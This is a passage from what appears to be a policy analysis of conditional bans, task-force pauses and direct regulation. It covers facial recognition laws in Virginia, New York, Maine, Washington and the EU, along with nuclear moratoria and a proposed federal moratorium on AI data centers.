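SB 741 had a sunset clause and expired on July 1, 2026. The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), a training document for prosecutors and police, lists it as expiring and includes no act extending it. Because SB 741 had amended the 2021 ban rather than permanently repealing it, the original wording took effect again. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty*, as it stood on July 17, 2026, shows the 2021 ban for campus police as effective from July 1. The section on local police should have reverted too, since SB 741 amended both.

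HB 2031 never covered the State Police. Their rules existed only in a section that SB 741 had added to the Code of Virginia, *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses*, which also expired on July 1. The expiry appears to have put local police back under a ban but left the State Police with neither a ban nor specific rules.

Legislators may have wanted the permission to lapse, or they may not have got round to the subject. So few departments used the software that nobody had much reason to press for a renewal. Virginia's sunset clause applied to an authorization, so local police lost a freedom when it took effect, whereas California police gained one when the state's body camera ban expired.

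### Facial recognition bills that did not pass

Massachusetts Senate Bill 1385 set more minimum requirements for an authorizing law than Virginia's did. Besides naming the permitted users and purposes and protecting civil rights, the law would have had to say which uses remained forbidden and set minimum accuracy rates, with separate figures by gender, skin color and age. It would also have needed rules on how long agencies could keep data and with whom they could share it, and a means of enforcing these terms.

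S.1385 did not pass, but the Massachusetts legislature took up facial recognition in its police reform bill of December 2020. The version it first sent to Governor Charlie Baker would have banned nearly all public agencies from using the technology. Baker refused to sign the bill with that provision, and they compromised on the current rule, which requires police to get a court order for searches. Massachusetts thus regulated facial recognition directly, without pausing its use first. The rules met some of the terms in S.1385, such as naming who may run searches, but did not set minimum accuracy rates.

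In Congress, the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act has followed the same model since 2020. It would stop federal agencies from using facial recognition and other biometric surveillance until an act of Congress explicitly permits it. That act would have to include nearly the same contents that S.1385 requires, and would also have to specify the type of biometric system rather than permit "biometrics" in general.

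The federal bill is also meant to restrict state and local police. Congress cannot order a state to pass a ban, so the bill would deny states and local governments access to Byrne grants, a major source of federal funding for policing, unless they adopted a substantially similar moratorium.

The bill made no progress in its first session. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2021 (Biometric Update, *US federal lawmakers reintroduce biometric surveillance moratorium*) and again in March 2023. *Jayapal, Markey Lead Colleagues on Legislation to Ban Government Use* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2023) names eight sponsors, all Democrats except Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent. In February 2026 several of the same members introduced a narrower bill, the ICE Out of Our Faces Act. It would ban the two federal immigration enforcement agencies from using facial recognition and make them delete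 the data they have collected (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use*, 2026). The latest attempt is the revival of the broader moratorium that Kimery reported in September 2026.

A conditional ban helps a technology's opponents only after the ban becomes law. Until then, they need a majority in both houses to pass it, and federal agencies can keep using facial recognition without any statute that names it.

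### The AI data center bill

Sanders's data center bill of March 2026 covers more than new buildings. U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers, including work already under way. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's version, U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), is dated June 4 and has the same conditions. The moratorium would last until Congress had passed one or more laws that ensure all of the following:

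- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families' health and well-being, privacy and civil rights, or "the future of humanity".
- Workers share in the economic gains from AI and robotics, through policies that prevent job losses and spread the companies' wealth.
- New and upgraded data centers do not raise consumers' electricity or utility bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment.
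- The communities affected can approve or reject each project.
- No project receives a government subsidy.
- The projects create union jobs with strong labor standards, including prevailing wages and apprenticeships.

One of these laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly.

That last requirement would have the most legal effect. Construction would still be illegal if Congress passed every item on the list but did not expressly end the moratorium. Congress could also end the moratorium expressly without passing anything on the list, and construction could almost certainly resume, because a later Congress is free to drop the conditions. The requirement does prevent disputes over whether the conditions have been met. Without it, a developer could argue in court that a new law on electricity prices had "ensured" enough, and a judge would have to decide whether a statute really prevents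 job losses.

The list would have direct legal force in another part of the bill, which would ban American companies from exporting chips and other computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. The ban would start on the day of enactment, when almost no country, including the United States, would have such laws. Express termination would end only the moratorium on construction, so the export ban could outlast it.

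Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's conditions are much harder to meet than Virginia's, which concerned only how police would handle one kind of software. They would withhold building permits until Congress passes new laws on product safety, employment, the distribution of wealth, energy and local planning. Congress has rarely passed major laws in so many fields within a few years. By Horton's test, conditions this demanding may turn a moratorium into a ban in practice.

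The sponsors would probably reply that the breadth is deliberate. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the bill as a reasonable pause in AI development, and in it Sanders argues that Congress is "way behind" in understanding the technology. Developers want to build quickly, so halting construction would give the whole industry a reason to want AI legislation. The plan depends on companies preferring these laws to a repeal of the moratorium, which they could lobby for at much less cost. WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber.

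The condition for lifting a ban can be something other than a new law. The bill's findings include a call for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

### Fifty years of nuclear moratoria

State bans on new nuclear power plants are much older than the facial recognition laws and show what happens to a conditional ban over decades. In 1976, shortly before voters rejected a stricter ballot measure, California's legislature barred new plants until the state's Energy Commission found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated technology for permanently disposing of high-level radioactive waste. The legislature reserved the right to reject the finding.

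On paper, California's law is a pause that ends when an outside condition is met, without a new law. In practice it has worked as a conditional ban, because the United States has never opened a permanent repository for spent fuel from power plants. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the site in 1987, but the project lost its funding around 2011. Nobody in California could bring about the condition, so only the legislature could realistically lift the ban. Illinois included both routes in its 1987 law, which barred construction until the federal government approved a means of disposal or the state legislature specifically approved the plant by statute.

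Two utilities challenged California's law, arguing that the federal Atomic Energy Act leaves the safety of nuclear plants to the federal government. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the ban. It accepted that a state could not stop construction because of fears about radiation. But states had always decided whether they needed new power plants and what electricity should cost, and California's stated reason was economic. A plant that ran out of room for its waste might have to shut down, and its customers would bear the cost. The Court declined to examine whether safety was the real motive. The ruling gave other states a model, and several adopted or kept similar conditions.

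Interest in nuclear power has since revived, and a number of legislatures have changed their minds.

| State | Ban adopted | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Montana | 1978, by ballot initiative | Repealed in 2021 |
| Connecticut | 1979 | Exempted the site of an existing plant in 2022 |
| Wisconsin | 1983 | Repealed in 2016 |
| Kentucky | 1984 | Replaced permanent disposal with a plan for safe storage in 2017 |
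| Illinois | 1987 | Allowed small reactors in a 2023 law and large ones in a 2026 law |
| West Virginia | 1996 | Repealed in 2022 |

These states changed their laws because legislators came to want the plants, for reasons that included climate policy, jobs and demand for electricity. They removed or relaxed the condition on waste even though it still had not been met. A demanding condition therefore did not prevent later legislators from changing the law, but it may have shaped what they thought they had to explain. Connecticut's ban remains in force for other sites, and California's had lasted 49 years by 2025. Montana's lasted 43 years before the state fully lifted or replaced it, and the others in the table lasted between 26 and 39.

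### Do conditional bans become permanent by neglect?

Critics of conditional bans object that a legislature can forget them and leave them in force long after the reasons for them have gone. The nuclear bans seem to support this objection, since most lasted a generation or more.

State bans on new nuclear reactors are weaker evidence than they look that conditional bans are hard to lift. For about thirty years after 1978, no American utility ordered a new reactor, even in states without a ban. Plants were expensive, demand for electricity was growing more slowly than the industry had forecast, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had frightened the public. A ban on something that nobody wants to build has little effect, so few people will try to repeal it. When companies became interested in reactors again, states began to lift their bans.

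Facial recognition followed a similar pattern, but faster. Virginia's police wanted the software, companies wanted to sell it, and the legislature lifted the ban in its first year. Vermont's investigators wanted an exception for one use and got it just as quickly. These cases suggest that conditional bans last until somebody with influence in the legislature wants them gone. A ban that lasts isn't necessarily neglected, because legislators who hear no complaints may have correctly judged that nobody minds it.

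The objection is stronger when the people who would gain from a technology are scattered or don't know they would gain. Police departments and utilities have lobbyists, but nobody speaks for a patient who might benefit from a treatment that no company has developed because a ban makes developing it pointless. A ban can also prevent the experience that would show it was unnecessary. A state with a nuclear ban, for example, could not find out what a newer reactor would have cost it to build.

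A ban may also last because lawmakers disagree, as in Port Ansel, where the council is tied and the ban stays even though everyone is paying attention to it. Opponents of a technology may prefer this kind of ban because a deadlock leaves it in place, which gives them a bargaining advantage.

A legislature can reduce the risk of neglecting the subject by requiring someone to report back on it. The data center bill would require the Secretary of Energy to report to Congress every quarter. Virginia required a study of its facial recognition rules by November 1, 2025, eight months before the rules expired. The agency delivered the study that November but made no recommendations because it had no reported use to analyze. The ban on local police use of the technology returned the following July.

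## Task-force pauses that wait for a report

Virginia's agency did its study during a fixed-term pause, and the pause's end date determined what the police could do. When a task-force pause ends can depend on the study instead.

Legislators have more to settle in a task-force pause than in a plain ban. They must choose who will do the study and give them questions, a budget, a deadline and perhaps the power to demand information. They must also specify who decides after the report arrives, and what the law will be if no report arrives.

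Under Port Ansel's task-force draft, the panel's report was enough to end the ban after ninety days. The council could instead write: "No department may use facial recognition until the city manager, having received the task force's report, authorizes it." Nobody could then lawfully permit the software before the report arrives, and each month the report is delayed would add a month to the ban.

Or the council could write: "This ordinance expires on January 1, 2029. The task force shall report by January 1, 2028." The report is then only advisory. If it is late, the ban still ends on time, and members may have to decide without it. Legally this is a fixed-term pause with a study attached, and it can lapse as California's did. Maine's data center bill took this approach, while New York's law on biometrics in schools makes the report a precondition for ending the pause.

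### New York: Lockport and the 2020 law

The school district in Lockport, a small city near Buffalo, installed a security system with 300 digital cameras. The system scanned the faces of people entering school buildings and compared them with a list of people barred from school property, according to *Amid moratorium, state issues report on use of biometrics in school settings* (Foss, 2023). The New York Civil Liberties Union sued the State Education Department in 2020 for approving the system. On December 22 of that year, Governor Andrew Cuomo signed a law suspending such technology in schools, which made the lawsuit moot.

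Supporters of the law expected different things from the study. Cuomo said facial recognition could bring "a host of benefits" but raised privacy concerns that the state had to examine. Kavanagh (2020), the Senate sponsor, predicted in *Governor Cuomo Signs Legislation Suspending Use and Directing Study of Facial Recognition* that officials would find the technology "neither necessary nor appropriate in schools". A study can win votes, as California's end date did, because people who disagree about a technology can still agree to study it.

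New York State's statute *Use of biometric identifying technology in schools* forbids public, private and charter schools from buying or using any tool that helps verify identity from bodily characteristics, including faces, fingerprints, voice and gait. Schools may still fingerprint job applicants and identify employees who have consented in writing. The ban lasts until July 1, 2022, or until the commissioner of education authorizes the technology, "whichever occurs later".

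Because of those three words, July 1, 2022, was only the earliest day the ban could end. If the commissioner had authorized facial recognition in 2021, schools would still have had to wait until July 2022. If she had authorized nothing by then, the ban would have continued. If the legislature had written "earlier" instead of "later", the ban would have ended by July 1, 2022, even if the study was unfinished.

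The commissioner cannot authorize anything until the director of the state's Office of Information Technology Services has issued a report, prepared in consultation with the State Education Department. New York gave this work to an existing agency instead of appointing a panel. The report must cover twelve topics, including whether false matches are more common for some groups of people, whether the technology protects students, how long schools may keep the data, what it costs to store the data securely, and whether schools should use police databases. The director must also hold public hearings and seek the views of teachers, parents and experts in security, privacy and civil rights.

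The statute sets no deadline for the report or for the commissioner's decision, and it doesn't require the commissioner to follow the report's recommendations. The governor and legislative leaders receive a copy but don't have to act on it.

### The report and the commissioner's order

The office published its report on August 7, 2023, thirteen months after the date in the statute. In its *State Education Department Statement* (2023), the New York State Education Department promised a decision within a few weeks.

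The office concluded that the risks of facial recognition in schools might outweigh the benefits. According to Foss, its concerns included data breaches, the effect of surveillance on students' mental health, and whether schools could afford adequate cybersecurity. The office was more open to screening visitors than to scanning students. It also thought other biometric tools, such as fingerprint readers, might be less risky because a school can't easily use them without a person's knowledge.

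The New York Civil Liberties Union welcomed the report. Jake Parker of the Security Industry Association called the report's examination of the subject "definitely incomplete" and said it relied on old research. He considered higher error rates for some groups "mostly a solved problem" in the newest software.

Commissioner Betty Rosa of the New York State Education Department issued her order on September 27, seven weeks after the report. It forbids schools to buy or use facial recognition until a commissioner issues a superseding order, and it counts applying for a grant to pay for the technology as buying it. Schools that had bought systems before December 20, 2020, with money from a state bond program for school technology had to stop using them and certify that they had stopped. Rosa cited studies that found potentially higher rates of false matches for several groups, including children,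 and noted that schools could use the technology without parents' consent. But she found little information about real cases in which facial recognition had helped prevent violence.

The order leaves every other biometric technology to individual schools, which must consider privacy, civil rights, effectiveness and parents' views. Rosa considered the concerns about fingerprinting minimal. For iris patterns, DNA, voice and gait, she wrote that the concerns were unknown because New York schools rarely or never used them. She thus counted the lack of demonstrated benefits against facial recognition, even though the ban ended for other technologies whose risks nobody had studied. The difference is defensible because studies had already found problems with facial recognition, but a school could now adopt voice identification with weaker evidence than the state had about facial recognition.

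The statute's text had not changed by February 2026, and the order has no end date. Facial recognition in New York schools is therefore under something close to a conditional ban, except that one appointed official can lift it. The report required by the statute is complete, and the text doesn't expressly require a new one. A future commissioner could apparently authorize facial recognition based on a 2023 study, or leave the ban in place long after the error rates Rosa cited have changed.

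### Maine: nine months between the report and the end date

Maine's LD 307 of 2026 combined a pause on large data centers with a council to study them. Under the Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307*, no town or state agency could accept an application or issue a permit for a data center with a load of 20 megawatts or more before November 1, 2027. The council's report was due on February 1, 2027, but the section containing the ban would have been repealed automatically on November 1 whether or not the council had submitted its report.

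The commissioner of energy resources would have chaired a council with thirteen other members. Six would have been state officials or heads of public bodies, including the public advocate, who represents utility customers. The rest would have come from the state's utilities, towns, an alliance of Wabanaki tribes, an environmental group and a labor organization. Data center companies would have had no seat, though the chair could have invited them to comment. The council would have had to hold at least five meetings and take public comments on its draft.

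The council would forecast electricity demand, look for ways to keep data centers from raising other customers' bills, and assess the data centers' effects on water, land and emissions. It would also consider what information developers should have to share, given their use of nondisclosure agreements. The bill gave the council no power to demand that information. The council's budget was $95,000 for outside technical help and facilitation.

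The nine months between the report and the end date gave lawmakers time to legislate. The energy committee could turn the council's recommendations into a bill in early 2027. Maine's longer session, held in odd-numbered years, usually ends in June, and ordinary laws take effect ninety days after the session adjourns, so new rules could have been in force by early autumn.

An earlier draft made this reasoning explicit by ending the ban ninety days after the new legislature's first session adjourned, which the sponsor, Representative Melanie Sachs, put at around October 2027, according to the Sun Journal. The final version's fixed date would have been easier for developers to plan around, but if the session had run past early August, the ban would have ended before any ordinary law took effect. The earlier wording would have kept the ban in place through an unusually long session. Maine's drafters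 nonetheless dealt with a timing problem that Maryland's one-year bill on facial recognition did not address.

#### The mill in Jay

The bill passed the House 79–62 and the Senate 21–13, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24, 2026. She supported a moratorium but objected to the bill's effect on a $550 million data center planned for the former Androscoggin paper mill in Jay. The mill accounted for an estimated 22 percent of the town's tax base when it closed in 2023, according to the Maine Governor's Office (*Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*).

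In her veto letter, Mills wrote that the project would create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. The project already had several permits and would reuse the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical equipment. She had backed an amendment to exempt it, but legislators rejected the amendment. Mills wrote that she "would have signed this bill if it had included" the amendment.

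Sachs had said that the pause was for future growth and would not impede projects well under way, such as one at the former Loring Air Force Base. But the wording barred agencies from issuing any approval for construction or operation, so a project that lacked even one permit would have had to stop.

An alternative text, the Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "B" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307*, would have let the Public Utilities Commission exempt some projects. Before the act took effect, a developer had to have control of the site and a confirmed supply of electricity. It also had to show that it could finance and build the project promptly. The commission had to find that the data center would not materially raise other customers' costs or harm local water resources. The Jay project might have qualified, but only after a formal hearing. The commission estimated that it would need $201,608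 for consultants to judge such requests, more than twice the budget for studying the whole industry.

Mills cited letters of support from the town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce. *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills ‘cover’* (O'Connor, 2026) describes emails showing that the developer encouraged some of this support by soliciting local letters to help her justify the veto. The support could still have been sincere, since the town had lost its mill and had obvious reasons to want the project, but the solicitation makes the letters weaker evidence of how widely people shared that view.

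The project stalled within two months. By June 12 the company that was to run the data center had withdrawn, and the town manager said the plan was on hold (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Developer halts plans for data center at former Jay paper mill*, 2026). The mill's owner kept looking for partners. In November he applied to state regulators for permits, and a day later Governor-elect Hannah Pingree said Jay should not be a "testing ground" for data centers (Valigra, *Hannah Pingree says Jay shouldn’t be data center ‘testing ground’*, 2026). LD 307 would have barred the state from accepting his applications.

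#### The council without the pause

Mills had promised to create a study commission herself, and she did so on April 29, the day the legislature sustained her veto. *Executive Order 5* (Mills, 2026) gives the Maine Data Center Advisory Council a deadline of January 29, 2027, and much the same goals as the council in LD 307. The order does not stop any permits. One of its opening clauses says the state should reduce risks "without precluding or delaying" responsible local projects.

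The order added at least two seats for large electricity users, data center developers or real estate developers. The State of Maine's *Maine Data Center Advisory Council* lists seventeen members, including executives from a research laboratory and a construction company. The council began meeting in June and held two public listening sessions in late summer. Its meetings are open, but the order exempts its records and deliberations from the state's public access law.

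The council published draft recommendations in early December 2026. It called for thorough protections against data centers' effects and invited public comments (Budion, 2026, *In draft report, advisory council says Maine needs thorough protections*). The recommended rules would also remove several incentives that developers often seek (Shepherd, 2026, *What Maine's proposed data center rules would do*).

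Maine therefore got nearly the same study that LD 307 called for, on nearly the same schedule, but without the pause. Developers could apply for permits throughout, and some towns passed their own restrictions. *Sen. Grohoski, Sen.-elect Warren announce plan for regulating data centers* (Butts, 2026) lists eight that had done so by November.

Senator Nicole Grohoski has resubmitted the moratorium for the 2027 session, without the council and with the same end date of November 1, 2027. As an emergency measure, her bill would take effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers. LD 307 fell short of that in each. If Grohoski sought only an ordinary majority, the ban would begin ninety days after the session ended and might last only a few weeks. Senator-elect Sophie Warren has submitted a bill to put the council's main recommendations into law. If it passes quickly, legislators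 may see less need for a pause.

### Washington and Colorado

Washington's 2019 bill SB 5528 required both a task force report and a certificate from the attorney general on accuracy and bias. A task force can meet its condition by finishing its report, even if it advises against the technology, but the attorney general could issue a certificate only if the software passed.

That was a demanding test in 2019. Spivack and Garvie cite a federal evaluation from that December, which found differences between demographic groups in most of the algorithms it covered. If the attorney general had treated any measurable difference as a bias problem, most of the software then available would have failed. But companies could have worked toward a certificate by improving their products, whereas they could do little to make a task force finish sooner.

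SB 5528 did not pass. In 2020, Washington instead passed a law that regulated facial recognition without pausing it. One section would have created a task force, but Governor Jay Inslee vetoed that section because the budget had no money for the task force.

Colorado's SB 22-113, passed in 2022, combined a task force with a pause that applied only to public schools, which could not sign new contracts for facial recognition until 2025. The task force covered the technology's use across state and local government, and other agencies could keep using it under new rules while the members worked. As in Maine's bill, the pause would end on a set date, so the task force could inform the legislature's next decision but could not extend the pause. Because the pause covered only new contracts, it was also gentler on schools than New York's order, which made them switch off systems they had already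 paid for.

### Cambridge, 1976: a citizens' board

The year after the Asilomar meeting, Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA experiments that required the second-highest level of containment under new federal guidelines. Some of the university's own scientists objected, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called public hearings. In July 1976 the city council asked for a three-month pause on experiments at that level and above, while less hazardous work continued. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology complied, so the city's power to enforce the pause was not tested.

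The city appointed residents who did not work on recombinant DNA to the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. They included a nurse, a physician and the owner of a heating-oil business. Over several months they questioned scientists from both sides, visited laboratories and had the two sides argue their case in a mock trial. The council extended the pause once to let them finish.

In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing the research under the federal guidelines and some further local safeguards. The council turned the recommendations into an ordinance the next month, about seven months after the pause began.

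Several things made this case easier than the later ones. The board had to answer a narrow question about one class of experiments at two universities, and it could build on the federal guidelines. The scientists who wanted to proceed had a strong reason to cooperate because their laboratory depended on the outcome. The council was also ready to act on the board's answer.

### Membership, authority, funding and delay

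Spivack and Garvie say that a task force may lack money, authority or the right members, but that a task-force pause is less likely than a plain fixed-term pause to lead back to unregulated use when it ends. That advantage depends on how the pause is worded. New York's statute offered it, but LD 307 did not, because its ban would have ended in November 2027 with or without new rules.

The cases don't show one right way to choose a task force's members. Washington's bill would have drawn on the communities most affected, while Cambridge chose residents with no professional stake in the research. New York had no members to choose, and the director only had to consult people. Maine is the closest comparison, because the governor's council kept most of the seats in LD 307 and added business representatives. It still drafted strong protections that developers would dislike, though a council without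 those representatives might have gone further.

Who had the authority to decide seems to have mattered more. Rosa could decide as soon as she had the report, and she took seven weeks. The board in Cambridge could only advise, but it answered to a city council that wanted to settle the matter. Maine's council has to hand its recommendations to a new governor and legislature, who may disagree with the recommendations or with each other. Giving the decision to an official avoids that deadlock but reduces accountability, because voters cannot directly remove New York's education commissioner, whom the state's Board of Regents appoints.

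A study's funding can also decide how long a ban lasts. Under New York's wording, the ban would have continued indefinitely if the legislature never paid for the report, so opponents of a technology could get a permanent ban without voting for one. In Maine, failing to fund the report would have helped developers, because the pause would have ended with no rules to replace it. New York avoided the problem by using an agency with its own staff. A Maine House amendment would have removed the $95,000 from the state's general budget and let the energy department seek reimbursement from the Public Utilities Commission, according to the Maine Legislature's *Fiscal Note for House Amendment to Committee Amendment "A"*.

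In New York, delay did the most harm to technologies that were never the main worry. Foss mentions paying for school lunches with a fingerprint as one possible use. A school that wanted to offer this had to wait 33 months, from the signing of the law to Rosa's order, for officials to conclude that fingerprinting raised only minimal concerns. The report took most of that time. The legislature had banned every kind of biometric technology together, so those that raised few concerns had to wait for the one that raised the most. It could have let the commissioner act on each technology separately, with a short report for each.

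A deadline is an obvious remedy for delay, and it seems to have helped in Maine, where the council had a draft ready about eight weeks before its final report was due. But the legislature must also decide what happens if the report is late. Whether a late report ends the ban or prolongs it, an agency that prefers that outcome can get it by working slowly. A legislature could instead take back the decision when a report is late, or let limited use begin under minimum rules, as Indiana's cultivated meat law does when its pause ends.

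Waiting makes sense only if the study could change the decision. Decision theorists study this question as the value of information. In 2020, Kavanagh predicted the result that Rosa reached on facial recognition nearly three years later. The study may have made more difference to the other technologies, which she released from the ban. She still had little evidence on whether facial recognition prevents violence in schools. The ban kept New York schools from producing any, so the state had to rely on experience elsewhere.

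## Direct regulation while use continues

If New York had let schools use facial recognition under rules, the state would have gained its own evidence on whether the software prevents violence. Students would have faced any false matches or other harms while the state gathered that evidence. Direct regulation always involves this trade-off, because officials learn from real use while any harm that the rules fail to prevent continues.

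### What the rules can require

Suppose Port Ansel's council chose direct regulation, and a detective has a picture of a suspected shoplifter from a store's camera. A rule on permitted purposes might allow face recognition searches only for violent felonies, so the detective couldn't run the picture. If the rule also covers theft, a warrant rule would require the detective to show a judge probable cause. An Idaho bill from 2020 required only reasonable suspicion.

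The council could also require independent tests of the software before the police buy it, and make a trained officer review any matches. If the detective arrests someone, a disclosure rule would require the police to tell the defendant about the search. The department would include the search in its annual report. An officer who used the software to look up a neighbor would face a penalty.

Spivack and Garvie found most of these elements in the bills they surveyed. Some bills also ban particular uses, such as live facial recognition or searches of driver's license databases, while allowing others.

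Their study opens with the case of Willie Allen Lynch, which shows why disclosure matters. Police in Jacksonville, Florida, arrested Lynch in 2015 for selling $50 worth of crack cocaine, and only a facial recognition search tied him to the sale. The search also returned four other possible suspects, but Lynch's lawyer learned nothing about them or about the software's accuracy. Lynch, who maintains his innocence, received an eight-year sentence.

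A warrant requirement or a limit on the purposes of searches might have prevented the search in Lynch's case, but a disclosure rule would have helped him only after his arrest. Disclosure and reporting rules also depend on the police admitting what they did, and three Virginia departments at first did not.

### Washington's SB 6280, provision by provision

In March 2020, Washington State passed Senate Bill 6280, the broadest of the regulatory laws that Spivack and Garvie describe. It governs state and local agencies' use of facial recognition and took effect on July 1, 2021. The law is now codified as *Chapter 43.386 RCW Facial Recognition*.

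An agency that wants the software must notify its legislative authority, such as a city council, and state the purpose. It must then write an accountability report that describes the software's limits, sets rules for using it and keeping data, and explains how the agency will deal with error rates above one percent. The agency must take public comments, hold at least three community meetings, and publish the final report ninety days before it starts using the software. The council receives the report but doesn't have to approve it.

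Software already under contract when the law took effect is exempt from this duty until the agency renews or extends the contract. *Washington State Facial Recognition Tech Law* (2020), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, warned that agencies had more than a year to sign contracts and so avoid writing a report.

**Human review and testing.** When the software affects decisions with legal or similarly serious consequences, for example in criminal justice, housing or employment, a trained person must review each decision and have the power to change it. Before using the software, the agency must test it in the conditions in which it will operate.

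**Tests for bias.** The vendor must give outsiders a technical means of testing the software for accuracy and for unfair differences between groups. If a test finds a material difference and the vendor confirms it, the vendor has ninety days to produce and carry out a plan to reduce it. The agency can keep using the software in the meantime, which SB 5528, the 2019 moratorium bill, would not have allowed.

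Agencies must train the people who operate the software, keep records of its use, and tell criminal defendants about that use before trial. Judges must report each year on surveillance warrants.

An agency needs a warrant to follow someone through public places over time or to identify people in real time, with exceptions for emergencies. A court order is enough to find a missing person or identify a dead one. A single search of a still image does not count as ongoing surveillance, so a detective can compare a shoplifter's picture with a mugshot database without going to a judge.

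Police may not treat a facial recognition match as the sole basis for probable cause, run a search using a sketch, or select people for surveillance because of their religion, politics or race.

The law exempts uses that federal rules require, including some at airports and seaports, and has a separate section for the state's driver's license agency.

Washington's chapter has no section on penalties, whereas Virginia's SB 741 made an unauthorized search a misdemeanor. A defendant in Washington might ask a court to exclude evidence from an unlawful search, but a person the police searched for but never charged would probably not find out about the search.

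Governor Jay Inslee signed SB 6280 on March 31, 2020, but vetoed the section creating a task force because it was unfunded. Washington governors can veto whole sections of a bill, and none of SB 6280's other rules depended on the task force. Agencies could therefore use facial recognition software without the study that might have shown whether the rules worked. If SB 5528 had passed and its task force had gone unfunded, its ban on government use would have continued.

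### Microsoft's case and the critics' case

Microsoft, which sells facial recognition and is based in Washington State, supported the law. The bill's sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, worked for the company. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had called for regulation in a December 2018 essay, *Facial Recognition: It's Time for Action*. He argued that without legislation, companies would face a race to the bottom in which careful vendors lose business to careless ones. He also argued that a ban would prevent valuable uses, such as finding missing people. Smith wanted governments to set minimum rules soon and improve them with experience.

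Several of the essay's proposals, including outside testing, human review and limits on ongoing surveillance, resemble provisions of SB 6280. A company is unlikely to propose rules it would struggle to meet, though the resemblance doesn't make these rules bad. Microsoft already sold its software as an online service, so giving testers access would have been fairly easy.

Microsoft soon stopped treating the state law as sufficient. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, it said it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until there was a national law grounded in human rights.

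Civil liberties groups had asked Washington's legislature to ban facial recognition at least temporarily. Davis Wright Tremaine thought the law's gap for existing contracts was probably one of their reasons. The groups also objected that the law would make police use look legitimate while leaving residents no way to refuse it. The Association of Washington Cities, in contrast, called the bill's reporting requirements onerous in *Changes to facial recognition fails to bring relief for local government* (2020).

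Spivack and Garvie report that some advocates worry regulatory bills use up the political capital available for an issue and may prevent stronger rules later. Once a legislature has passed a law on facial recognition, members can tell voters they have dealt with the issue. Narrow bills are also easier to pass because police and companies support them.

It is hard to tell whether this happened in Washington. The state has not since adopted a moratorium, but SB 5528 might have failed even without a rival bill. Any such effect would have been limited to state law, because SB 6280 left local governments free to pass stricter rules. In June 2021, a month before SB 6280 took effect, King County, which includes Seattle, banned its own departments from using facial recognition. Bellingham voters approved a similar ban that November.

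There is also little evidence on how Washington's law has worked. It is unclear how many agencies avoided the accountability report by signing contracts early, or how often human reviewers overruled a match. The state chose to learn from continued use, but its agencies send their reports to many separate councils, and the state does not have to combine them. Virginia at least made one agency analyze its police departments' figures.

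### Europe: from a proposed ban to the AI Act

In January 2020, journalists obtained a draft of the European Commission's white paper on AI. It included an option to ban facial recognition in public places for three to five years, with possible exceptions for research and security, while officials worked out how to assess the technology's effects and manage its risks. But the draft called a ban a far-reaching measure that could hold back the technology, and described relying on the GDPR as preferable.

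Technology companies disagreed about the ban. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, was open to a temporary one, while Smith compared a ban to using a meat cleaver where a scalpel would do. In its February 2020 white paper, the Commission dropped the ban and called for a public debate on when such systems might be justified.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to prohibit real-time biometric identification in public places without exceptions, but national governments wanted exceptions for their police. The final act, adopted in 2024, prohibits police from using it except in certain cases, and these rules have applied since February 2, 2025.

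Article 5 prohibits police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places unless it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding or identifying a suspect in one of the serious crimes the act lists, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

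Even then, the police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for. They must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system, and get permission from a court or an independent authority whose decision is binding. In an emergency they can start without permission but must apply for it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data. Separate, looser rules cover searches of recorded footage, and the GDPR governs a shop that uses the technology for its own purposes.

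Use for any of the three purposes is prohibited in a member state until that state passes a law permitting it, as Italy did in September 2026. Article 5 therefore works like a conditional ban at the national level. It also sets minimum requirements for what the authorizing law must contain. Unlike Virginia's, these requirements are binding, because EU law overrides conflicting national law. Italy's parliament, for example, cannot remove the requirement for independent permission.

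Because the EU rejected the temporary ban, it had no specific limits on real-time identification until 2025. A three-year ban that began in 2020 would have lapsed in 2023, before the EU adopted the AI Act. Even a five-year ban, the longest in the leaked draft, would have lasted only until the year the limits began to apply. Existing privacy law applied in the meantime, which made the delay less risky than it would have been in most American states.

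### New York: a pause and standing rules in one bill

A legislature can also pass a pause and permanent rules together, as New York's did for data centers in June 2026. Advocates had wanted a three-year ban. In WAMC's *New York to adopt nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026), Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie called the one-year pause a compromise and said the bill combined several others.

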